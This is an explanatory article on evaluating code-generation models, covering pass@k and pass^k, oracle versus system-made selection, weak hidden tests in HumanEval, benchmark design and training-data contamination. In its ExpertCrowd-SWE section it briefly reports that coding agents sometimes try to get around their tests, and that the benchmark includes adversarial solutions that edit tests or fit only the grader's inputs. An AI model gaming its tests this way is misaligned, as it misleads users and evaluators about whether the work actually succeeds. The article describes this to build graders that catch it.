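Two systems with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in this respect. Suppose one system always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task:

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
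|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |

Users of the system that always solves the same half of the tasks can learn which tasks to give it, but they waste money if they retry the ones it fails. With the other system, trying again works very well for users who can recognise a correct program, but those who can't would have to distrust everything it writes.

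The last row of the table uses pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all *k* samples pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this metric in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, whose users expect the right answer every time. In their tests, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer and changes the shop's records. A program then compares the records with the ones correct handling would have produced.

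The estimate of pass^k for one task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of sets of *k* samples in which every sample succeeded. Only one of the 45 possible pairs of to-do apps contains two working apps, so the estimate of pass^2 is 2.2%. Here the shortcut gives 0.2², or 4%, which is too high rather than too low because it can count the same working app twice.

In the retail tasks, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was about 25%. If every task had had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some requests correctly almost every time and been unreliable on others.

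The spread is still wide for some newer models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports three attempts by GLM-5.3-Flash at each of 48 tasks in one category. The reported rates imply that the model succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15. On the 11 tasks with one or two successes, a user's impression of the model would have depended on which attempt she saw. Some coding benchmarks now publish both ends of this range. For its Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel (2026) lists pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 for current models. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 62.1% when its code only had to pass the behavioural tests.

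Picking the best of many attempts can also hide an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a Qwen model on about 500 business tasks. One version had received extra training through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to success more likely. It did better on single attempts in all five groups of tasks, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. With five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost disappeared. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. A company that compared only the best of 20 attempts would have missed most of the improvement its customers were likely to notice.

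### Three scores for one model

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex further on correct, self-contained functions and called it Codex-S. They reported three HumanEval scores for it, each with a different rule for choosing the answer:

| How the answer is chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample, with no choice | 37.7% |
| The model's own probabilities pick one of 100 samples | 44.5% |
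| Oracle selection from 100 samples | 77.5% |

The 37.7% is what a person gets by asking once and using the answer.

A person could get the 44.5% result from a product that generates 100 programs in the background and displays one. For each program, the software averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in it, then picks the program with the highest average. It uses the average because a plain sum counts against long programs, and Chen and colleagues found that choosing by the sum could be slightly worse than choosing at random. Choosing by the average needs no tests, but generating 100 programs costs more than generating one.

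The 77.5% is the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct. To benefit, a user has to be able to recognise a correct program. A programmer who wrote thorough tests before asking for the code could come close to that rate. Someone without tests might have to read all 100 programs to find a correct one, which could take longer than writing the function.

Oracle selection gained 39.8 percentage points over a single sample, while selection by the model's own probabilities gained only 6.8, about a sixth as much. A user who had only those probabilities to choose by would therefore have missed most of the apparent benefit of sampling.

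*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing oracle scores as an upper bound rather than an estimate of what a deployed system would achieve. In its experiment on 281 spreadsheet tasks, a single attempt solved 142. The oracle score, which counts a task as solved if any of several parallel attempts succeeded, was 154. When the model instead revised its answer repeatedly and the researchers graded only the last version, the total fell to 127, despite using more computation than a single attempt. An oracle score can never fall as attempts are added.

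Even a few visible tests can close much of the gap between a single sample and the best of many. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a collection of programming problems that come with three example inputs and outputs. On the introductory problems, a single sample was correct 4.1% of the time. They generated 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that gave the right output on all three examples. A sample from this group passed the hidden tests 22.8% of the time. Oracle selection, which uses the hidden tests to choose from all 1,000, would have reached 25.0%. Anyone with the problem statement could have filtered the samples the same way, so 22.8% fairly describes what the method delivers.

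### When the system does the choosing

The APPS result suggests that picking from many samples is legitimate only when the system itself makes the choice, using no information beyond what is available when a person uses it. The hidden tests are then used to grade what the system chose. Readers also need to know how many samples the system generated and what they cost, especially when comparing it with a system that made one attempt.

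DeepMind designed AlphaCode around this kind of selection. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how it tackled programming contests, in which people have about three hours to solve between five and ten problems. Each problem comes with a few examples, and the contest's server checks submissions against hidden tests. AlphaCode worked in four steps:

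1. It generated a very large number of programs, up to a million per problem in some experiments. Half were in Python and half in C++, and the prompts contained randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings to make the programs more varied.
2. It ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which was about 99% of them. On roughly one problem in ten, nothing survived.
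3. A separate model invented further inputs. AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on these and grouped together the ones that gave identical outputs. The correct outputs for these inputs were unknown, but programs that behaved alike were probably different ways of writing the same solution.
4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to agree, so large groups were the better bet.

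Li and colleagues call the resulting metric *n*@*k*, the share of problems solved when the system generates *k* samples and may submit *n* of them. When *n* equals *k*, this is the same as pass@*k*. On one set of problems newer than the training data, AlphaCode's 10@*k* rose from 21.0% with 1,000 samples to 34.2% with a million.

The researchers also entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months. The two figures differ, probably because stronger programmers enter more contests. The ranking also depended on speed, since contestants lose points for taking longer. AlphaCode's average ranking would have been in the top 48.4% if it had needed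 no time, and in the top 77.2% if it had used all the time available.

Allowing AlphaCode ten submissions per problem gives it a limited form of oracle selection, because a problem counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests. The comparison with people is still reasonable, since human contestants may also resubmit and the contest penalizes everyone for wrong submissions. AlphaCode needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. When Li and colleagues removed the limit of ten, the average rose to 28.8 and its ranking improved to the top 48.8%. The contest rules allowed this, but AlphaCode then relied much more on the contest server to find the right program. Even the result with ten submissions is too optimistic for a user who has no such server.

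A system can also decline to answer. Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, had a Codex model write 100 programs for each problem and, separately, write tests for them. A small statistical model then estimated each program's chance of being correct from the tests it passed and the number of other programs that behaved the same way. If no program scored above a chosen threshold, the system gave no answer. With a low threshold, the system offered a correct program first on 93.4% of the HumanEval problems for which any of the 100 was correct. With a threshold high enough to eliminate wrong answers on the benchmark, that fell to 44.4%. With a threshold between these two, it answered 90.7% of those problems correctly, and nine out of ten answers it gave were right. Someone working on payroll software may prefer a system that often gives no answer to one that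 is sometimes wrong.

### How much a current system recovers

Coding agents now use similar methods on whole software projects, where there may be no examples to check against. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight independent attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Language models acting as critics rejected patches that looked wrong. Other models compared the remaining patches in pairs and voted, and the patch that won the most pairings became the answer. None of these models saw the hidden tests.

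A separate single run solved 67.0% of the tasks. By choosing among eight patches for each task, the system solved 76.4%. It would have solved 79.0% if it had chosen a correct patch whenever there was one. The system therefore captured 78% of the possible gain over a single run, compared with about 17% for Codex-S choosing by its own probabilities. The benchmarks and methods differ, but the large change suggests that judging code has become much more practical.

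Sunkaraneni and colleagues explain how an unreliable judge can still be useful if it votes repeatedly. Suppose a judge picks the better of two patches 60% of the time. If it casts 25 independent votes, the majority is right about 85% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because it tends to pick patches that look tidy, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. In some of their experiments, using a poor judge gave worse results than making a single attempt.

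Judges also chose better when they had more information. In a test with another model, Qwen3.6-27B, giving the judges access to the project's code raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. The set of patches stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better selection. Oracle selection, which picks a correct patch whenever one exists, would have solved 79.2%.

For 89% of the tasks that the GPT-5.4 nano system still failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so no judge could have chosen a correct one. Eight more attempts raised the oracle score by only 0.2 points, to 79.2%. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving, which may be well below 100%. A levelling-off after 16 attempts does not prove that the model cannot solve the remaining tasks, since some may have success rates as low as that of the hardest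 Codex problem.

A stronger model may be a better use of money than repeated attempts by a weaker one. One version of the GPT-5.4 nano system solved 76.2% of tasks and cost $1.10 per task. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% for $1.29 per task as of September. Different teams measured the two costs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a score based on parallel attempts should be reported with its cost.

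The candidates can also come from more than one model. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys, which generates and selects its own patches and scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 3.5. When the lab used the same selection method on patches from several leading systems, the score rose to 66.2%, higher than any of those systems achieved alone. The 66.2% is a fair score for the combination, as long as readers don't take it as the score of a single model.

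### When one verified program is the whole result

The aim of algorithm discovery is to find one program that is better than any known before. Suppose a researcher wants the shortest possible fixed list of steps that sorts any 20 numbers, where each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, such a list sorts any 20 numbers if it sorts every sequence of 20 zeros and ones. There are just over a million of these sequences, and a computer can check them all.

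If a system finds a shorter list than anyone had before, the number of failed attempts affects only the cost, because everyone can use the list without running the system again. Selection here is as good as oracle selection, because the researcher has a complete check and doesn't need a model to guess which candidate is right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a similar case with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, where a check suited to the task recovered essentially all of the gain from repeated sampling.

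Even a valid discovery is weak evidence of how likely the system is to succeed on the next problem. If researchers try 500 problems and publish only the three on which the system found something new, those three results are valid, but readers also need to know about the other 497 to estimate the system's chance of success on a new problem.

This kind of selection also depends on a check that covers everything the researcher claims. A million sequences are enough for the sorting problem only because of the theorem. Most programs have no such shortcut and far too many possible inputs to try them all, so benchmark builders have to choose a few tests and hope that wrong programs fail at least one.

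## Benchmarks that run the code against hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. To turn her to-do-list video into a benchmark, the developer could first ask someone else to write 100 requests for small apps and the checks each app must pass. She would then run the system on all 100 and report every result. Anyone with the same requests and checks could repeat her test or run a rival system on it.

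This stops her from picking a request that suits the system, leaving out the failures or grading one system more kindly than another, choices that made the video hard to interpret. But the person who writes the requests still decides what kind of work the score measures, and the checks still determine what counts as success. Poor choices of both requests and checks have distorted real benchmarks.

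### How HumanEval works

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems comes with a correct solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. For example, more than ten public GitHub projects contained solutions to problems from the contest website Codeforces, some of which also appear in the APPS collection. Writing new problems made it less likely that Codex had been trained on the answers, though they note that it did not guarantee this.

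To test a sample, the software gives the model the start of the function, usually with an example or two, and withholds the solution and the unit tests. The model would otherwise keep writing after finishing the function, so the software stops it when it begins something new. Another program then runs the finished function on the test inputs in a sandbox.

The sandbox is an isolated environment that protects the researchers' computers. Some programs on GitHub are malicious, and a model trained on them might write harmful code. An ordinary mistake can also do damage, for example by deleting files. Chen and colleagues put a protective layer between the generated code and the computer's operating system, and blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

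### Why similar text is a poor test

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They often used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of words in the output also appear in the reference.

This works badly for programs. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Suppose the reference solution is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, and two models give these answers:

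| Answer | Similarity to the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `return [i - 1 for i in l]` | Differs by one character | Wrong for every list that contains a number |
| `return list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))` | Shares only a few fragments | Correct |

A comparison of the text would favour the wrong answer.

To check whether this happens in practice, Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for samples from their largest Codex model and plotted correct and incorrect programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. Four problems are a small sample, but the explanation, that very different programs can do the same job, applies to programming in general. A model could therefore get better BLEU scores without writing correct programs more often.

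Chen and colleagues also argue that running tests is closer to how programmers judge code, since many teams accept a change only after it passes their tests. Researchers call this standard functional correctness, which means that the program must behave correctly, however it is written.

### A larger set of easier problems

Austin and colleagues at Google published a similar benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), in the same year. They asked workers with basic knowledge of Python to write 974 problems, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. Half of the solutions are no more than five lines long. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical, such as calculating the volume of a sphere.

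Collecting problems this way produced a larger but less carefully prepared set than HumanEval. One problem calls for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without specifying which squares to count. The researchers later checked and corrected a subset by hand, which left 426 problems.

The first published scores for MBPP and HumanEval were measured under different conditions. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP's test problems, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed, and the model could see the tests. Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval is for a single sample and hidden tests. Codex reached roughly 70% with 100 samples, which would be a fairer comparison, although the problems would still differ.

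### How a wrong program passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a false pass on HumanEval. The function should return the elements that two lists have in common, in increasing order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's version sorts the common elements, but its last line converts the result into a set, which can undo the sorting because Python sets do not preserve order.

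| First list | Second list | Correct answer | ChatGPT's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows use inputs from HumanEval, and the function passes them all. Liu and colleagues added the fourth. The standard version of Python keeps a very small set in eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder when divided by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore happen to come out in order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and goes into the first slot, ahead of 1. In the original inputs shown here, 8 appears in the first list but never in both, so these tests don't expose the error.

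Adding more random tests helps, but they can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects 5% of possible inputs, eight randomly chosen tests will all miss it about 66% of the time, while several hundred will almost certainly catch it. If it affects one input in 10,000, even 764 random tests will all miss it about 93% of the time. Good testers therefore pick inputs where programs tend to go wrong, such as empty lists, negative numbers and the last day of a month.

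### Adding tests to old problems

Li and colleagues on DeepMind's AlphaCode team measured how common false passes were. From each of several collections of problems, they took 50 that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. One collection was CodeContests, which they assembled mostly from programming competitions.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Samples per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
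|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% |
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% |

With only 50 programs per collection, these rates are approximate. The true rate for HumanEval could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

They also do not show what an ordinary user would get from one attempt, because drawing many samples gives wrong programs more chances to pass the tests. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 samples and writes a wrong program that passes the tests once in 1,000. A million samples would then contain about ten correct programs and 1,000 false passes. A user who drew one sample would almost certainly get neither a correct program nor a false pass.

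To create more tests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same answer. They also dropped evaluation problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests. They dropped problems whose tests all had the same answer too, because a program that always printed "YES" could have passed some of them.

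The improved tests still often missed slow programs. Contest rules limit how long a program may run, and 46% of the accepted programs the team read were wrong or too slow. AlphaCode's score of 34.2% on CodeContests may therefore include solutions that a real contest would have rejected. Its rankings in simulated contests avoid this problem because Codeforces graded those programs with its own complete tests.

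Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests in a similar way, using a system called EvalPlus. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggested about 30 inputs meant to expose mistakes. Software then altered these to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus ran the reference solution and the model's program on every input, and failed the program if the answers differed. For 83 problems, the researchers also wrote rules to remove inputs that the function was never supposed to handle.

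"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" reports that HumanEval+ raised HumanEval's average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 Chen and colleagues reported for HumanEval, partly because four problems check more than 100 random inputs each.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models tested. GPT-4's fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with one answer per problem, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed HumanEval's tests were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an openly available model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1% and so overtook ChatGPT. They were then only about six problems apart, too few to establish which model was better, but the change shows that weak tests can favour one model over another.

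Most of the benefit came from a small number of tests. Liu and colleagues selected a set averaging 16.1 per problem, which included tests that had caught wrong programs written by other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set, close to its result on the full one. They also selected tests by code coverage, choosing ones that together ran every branch of the reference solution that the full set ran. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on those, so these tests missed most of its wrong programs. A test can run a faulty line with an input that doesn't reveal the fault.

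Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One function meant to check whether a date is valid rejects 31 December. Python groups "and" before "or", so a missing pair of brackets made the 30-day limit apply to every month. None of HumanEval's tests for that problem revealed the mistake. If Liu and colleagues had used this function to work out the expected answers for their new tests, correct programs would have failed, so they rewrote and tested all the reference solutions first.

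### Scores near the ceiling

HumanEval and MBPP are now too easy to show which of the leading models is better. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, reports that these models score 95% or higher on both benchmarks and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports a best score of 97.4% on the Python part of HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, but only 86.2% on MBPP. The two sources may have used different models or different versions of MBPP, but in both, the best HumanEval scores leave little room for improvement.

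Once scores are this high, a model's last few points may depend on how it handles the benchmark's mistakes. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) point to a HumanEval problem that gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, although it is actually 8. ChatGPT also answered 15 when they asked it in December 2023, which suggests that it had learned the mistake from the benchmark.

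Koohestani and colleagues then spent more than 100 hours revising all 164 problems by hand, and had an independent reviewer check the changes. They called the result HumanEvalNext. Ten open models scored an average of 31 percentage points lower on it than on HumanEval. The revision also made many of the problems harder, so the drop doesn't measure how many false passes the original allowed.

*Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, treats even the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests as useful only for comparison with earlier work. These versions can still identify a weak model, and they are cheap to run.

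### What most benchmarks leave out

HumanEval's problems are well known because so many people have examined it. Most benchmarks receive much less attention. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, drew up a checklist of 55 good practices, called How2Bench, and used it to survey 274 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. Most benchmarks omitted some basic precautions:

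| Practice | Share of benchmarks that followed it |
|---|---|
| Checking the quality of the problems, for example by reading them | About 30% |
| Taking steps against contamination | About 20% |
| Considering how much of the code the tests cover | 8.7% |
| Repeating the evaluation to allow for chance | 35.4% |
| Publishing the prompts | 47.4% |
| Describing the hardware and software used | 3.6% |

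The score may be wrong without the first three practices, and other people may be unable to reproduce even a correct score without the prompts and a description of the setup. About 11% of the benchmarks were missing some of their data or were not publicly available, so outsiders could not rerun them properly.

The survey relied on papers and published files, so some teams may have taken precautions they never wrote down. It also gave little-used benchmarks the same weight as HumanEval, so its percentages do not describe the benchmarks behind most published scores. But a benchmark's faults can spread, since more than 18% of those surveyed supplied data for later ones.

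The large number of benchmarks also allows selective reporting. Koohestani and colleagues counted 273 in their review, 71 of them published in 2024 alone. A company that runs its system on 20 benchmarks and announces only the best five results has cherry-picked, even if it followed every benchmark's rules exactly.

### A current design

ExpertCrowd-SWE, which Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues presented in November 2026, addresses many of these weaknesses. Its tasks are 100 requests for changes to 87 open-source projects, rather than short functions, and they cover 11 programming languages. Engineers wrote the requests for projects they know well, describing what they wanted but not how to do it. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

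The engineers were not allowed to base a task on a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of the tasks so others can inspect them, and keep the other 76 private so they do not end up in training data. As a result, outsiders cannot check the private tasks for mistakes.

Every grader has to pass a test of its own before the researchers use it. The grader must give full marks to the author's solution and zero both to the untouched project and to a change that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks also come with further example solutions:

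- Alternative solutions, included for 35 tasks, are correct but differ from the author's. The grader has to accept them, which guards against false fails.
- Lazy solutions, included for 42 tasks, do little or nothing and must score low.
- Adversarial solutions, included for 30 tasks, try to cheat, for example by editing the tests or handling only the inputs that the grader uses. The grader has to reject them.

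HumanEval had no such checks, and adversarial examples matter more now that coding agents sometimes try to get around their tests. But a grader that passes these checks can still misgrade solutions that nobody thought to include.

The scoring rule gives partial credit. An agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted requirements earns 90%, but its score might be capped at 60% if the task's author marked the missing one as essential. Some tasks also have absolute conditions, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone, and an agent that breaks one gets zero. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs of a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came sixth overall, averaged 75.6%.

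Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each of seven models five times on every task in early October 2026:

| Model | Average score | Runs that earned full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

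The second column better shows how often a user would get a finished change. Even the best model earned full credit in only about a quarter of its runs, although it usually completed much of the work. The gap between the top two models is small enough to be due to chance.

When a run reached the limit on steps or output length, the researchers excluded it and ran the task again, which probably helped Opus 5.5. This happened 27 times with Opus 5.5 and 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but never with GPT-6 Astra. A user whose agent ran out of steps would probably regard that as a failure. Counting the 27 runs as zeros would lower Opus 5.5's score by roughly three points, which is most of its lead.

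### Choosing tasks because models fail them

Vrdoljak and colleagues had a good reason to choose tasks that current models found difficult. On DeepSWE, another recent benchmark with original tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two leading models all score between 71.4% and 72.3%, so the results hardly help anyone choose between them. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models are spread over almost 35 points. The harder tasks are probably one reason for the wider spread, though the benchmarks also differ in scoring rules and scaffolds.

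The disadvantage is that the scores no longer describe typical performance. Suppose a model completes 900 of a company's 1,000 routine requests, and someone builds a benchmark from the 100 it failed. The model would score very badly on that benchmark despite completing most of the company's actual work. Its score would probably be above zero, because some of the original failures were bad luck and a second attempt might succeed. The selection for ExpertCrowd-SWE was less extreme, but it also lowers scores. Showcase videos have the opposite bias, because people choose tasks that the system completed successfully.

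This kind of selection can also affect comparisons between models. While building the tasks, the engineers ran Claude Opus 5 on each one five times. If those results influenced which tasks they kept, the benchmark may contain more tasks that Opus 5 is bad at than it otherwise would. Newer Claude models might share some of those weaknesses, which would put them at a disadvantage against models from other companies.

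Picking the hardest tasks also risks picking broken ones, since no model can do well on a task with a faulty grader. Vrdoljak and colleagues required the engineers to investigate whenever all five trial runs scored zero. On the hardest task in the final set, which involves adding an output format to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task author's solution earns full marks, so the task is possible, but the request may not give an outsider enough information to meet every requirement. The researchers plan to have an independent judge review the graders' decisions on a sample of runs.

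The choice of tasks affects these scores more than luck during the runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs on the same 100 tasks would move a model's score by less than two points in either direction, while using a different but equally reasonable set of tasks could move it by three to six. Neither estimate covers a switch from difficult tasks to ordinary ones, which could change the scores much more. A company that wants to know how well a model would handle its routine work may learn more by testing it on a random sample of the company's own recent requests.

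## Testing on problems the system has not seen

A company's own recent requests are also useful as a test because the model has probably never seen them. People copy public benchmark problems, with their solutions, into code projects, tutorials and forum posts, and AI companies collect training data from the same places. This contamination tends to increase as a fixed public test gets older, so later models may answer more of it from memory.

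A test score alone does not show how many of the answers a model remembered. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *m* of the problems and can work out a share *p* of the rest. Its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. A model that remembers 30% of the answers and can work out 60% of the rest scores 72%. A model that remembers 60% and can work out 30% of the rest also scores 72%. On new problems of the same kind, the first would score 60% and the second 30%.

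Anyone who has the training data can search it for exact copies of test problems. Reworded copies and solutions posted without the problem are harder to find. The makers of the leading models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers usually look for contamination indirectly, with a held-out test, which uses problems that played no part in the system's training or development.

Systems often score lower on held-out tests, for at least three reasons:

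- The new problems resemble the training problems, but the model cannot recall their answers.
- The new problems are of a different kind. A model that has learned from thousands of to-do apps may struggle with an invoicing tool.
- The system could check its work against visible examples, while the hidden tests cover other cases.

### Problems from a random generator

The small neural synthesizers of the 2010s mostly struggled with unfamiliar kinds of problem. Few real examples existed for them to learn from, so researchers generated millions by creating random programs and running them on random inputs. They often tested the synthesizers on new problems from the same generator, so the test problems had the same peculiarities as the training problems.

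Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, trained a network in this way to write short programs that edit text, for example by turning "January" into "jan". They reported results on 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets and left out most of their results on generated problems, because the choice of generator can make such a test arbitrarily easy or hard. Each spreadsheet task came with ten examples. The network saw four, and its program had to give exactly the right output for the other six.

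RobustFill solved 92% of the real tasks. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier neural system had solved 97% of its generated problems but only 38% of the real ones. A reader who saw only the 97% figure would have thought the earlier system was better.

Excel's FlashFill feature also scored 92%, but this was not a held-out result because its developers had built it using the same 205 tasks. RobustFill had learned only from generated programs. FlashFill has no neural network that could memorise answers, but developers can also fit a system to a test by adjusting it until the test cases work.

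*Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the quirks of a data generator can matter. It used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid of walls and markers. The network sees five pairs of grids, one from before the program runs and one from after, and has to write the program. Its answer counts as correct if it also works on a sixth pair.

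Shin and colleagues kept the programs in the existing test set and replaced the grids with more varied ones. They also tried grids with unusual features, and programs that were rare in the training data:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 73.52% |
| Same programs, more varied grids | 27.9% |
| Grids mostly covered in tall piles of markers | 0.04% |
| Programs with a loop inside a condition | 2.23% |
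| Programs with a loop inside another loop | 0.64% |

Programs with nested loops are harder to work out, which may explain part of the last two results, but difficulty cannot explain the network's failures on the simplest programs, which contain only actions such as "move" or "turn left". The network scored 99.24% on these programs in the original test set. When the researchers generated new ones, it found only 16% of those with a single action and 73% of those with eight. Every program in the training data contained at least two actions, and at least one of them was always "move".

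The researchers then trained the same type of network on more varied grids. Accuracy on the unusual grids rose by 42 to 69 percentage points, and on grids covered in tall piles it rose from 0.04% to about 69%. This type of network could solve such problems, but the original training data had not prepared it for them.

Clymo and colleagues trained four networks for the list-processing language used in DeepCoder, each on data from a different generator, and tested every network on data from all four generators. Each network ranked the language's functions by how likely they were to appear in the target program, and the researchers measured how often all the functions the program used ranked near the top.

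The four networks did almost equally well on data from their own generators, so the usual test would have shown little difference between them. Each did worse on data from the other generators, but by very different amounts. The networks trained on randomly sampled inputs had particular trouble with inputs that another program had selected to bring out varied behaviour. When the networks guided a search for programs, one trained on similar data cut total search time by about a quarter compared with the worst one. Clymo and colleagues conclude that tests on "friendly" artificial data may overstate the benefits of machine learning.

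### Changing the question

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can also memorise particular answers. Someone who has memorised an exam answer may give it even after the question has changed. Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, looked for this behaviour in Codex. They took 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a site where programmers practise and the site's own tests grade their answers, and then removed or changed parts of the problems:

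| What Codex received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The full problem | 111 of 115 |
| The problem without its input and output format | 84 of 100 |
| Only the first sentence, which did not state the task | 33 of 88 |
| A similar problem with a different task | 3 of 20 |

One of the shortened prompts said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, which was the task in the missing part of the problem. It is hard to see how Codex could have done this without having seen the problem before. The 84 solutions without a stated format are weaker evidence that it had seen the problems. HackerRank problems follow conventions, such as giving the number of items on the first line, so a model trained on other problems from the site could have produced some of the correct formats.

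The changed tasks provide the most useful comparison. Codex solved an original problem that involved finding the sum of the numbers in a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex still wrote a program for the sum. Multiplying numbers is no harder to program than adding them, so memory explains the failure much better than difficulty does. But only 20 problems were easy to change in this way, and they may not be typical of the 115.

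They also changed some problems from HumanEval, which OpenAI had tried to keep out of the training data. Codex could write a function for the logical operation XOR, as the original problem required, but not for NAND or XNOR. This may be because XOR is more common in the code Codex learned from, rather than because Codex was recalling a particular answer.

Rewording a problem can also make it harder. In one variant of a counting exercise, Codex treated "twenty-three" as a subtraction. A drop in the score is therefore convincing only if the new version is as clear and easy as the old one. Researchers also need to keep producing new versions, because later models may be trained on published ones.

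Where the training data is available, researchers can compare it with the test directly. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) ranked problems in HumanEval and MBPP by how closely they resembled material in the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the study found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the most and least similar problems.

The gap shows that systems succeed more often on familiar problems, but memory may not explain all of it. Programmers write simple functions more often than complicated ones, so problems with many close matches in public code are probably easier on average. One way to check would be to give the same problems to a model trained on different data. If that model also did better on the same ones, difficulty would explain much of the gap.

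### Problems newer than the model

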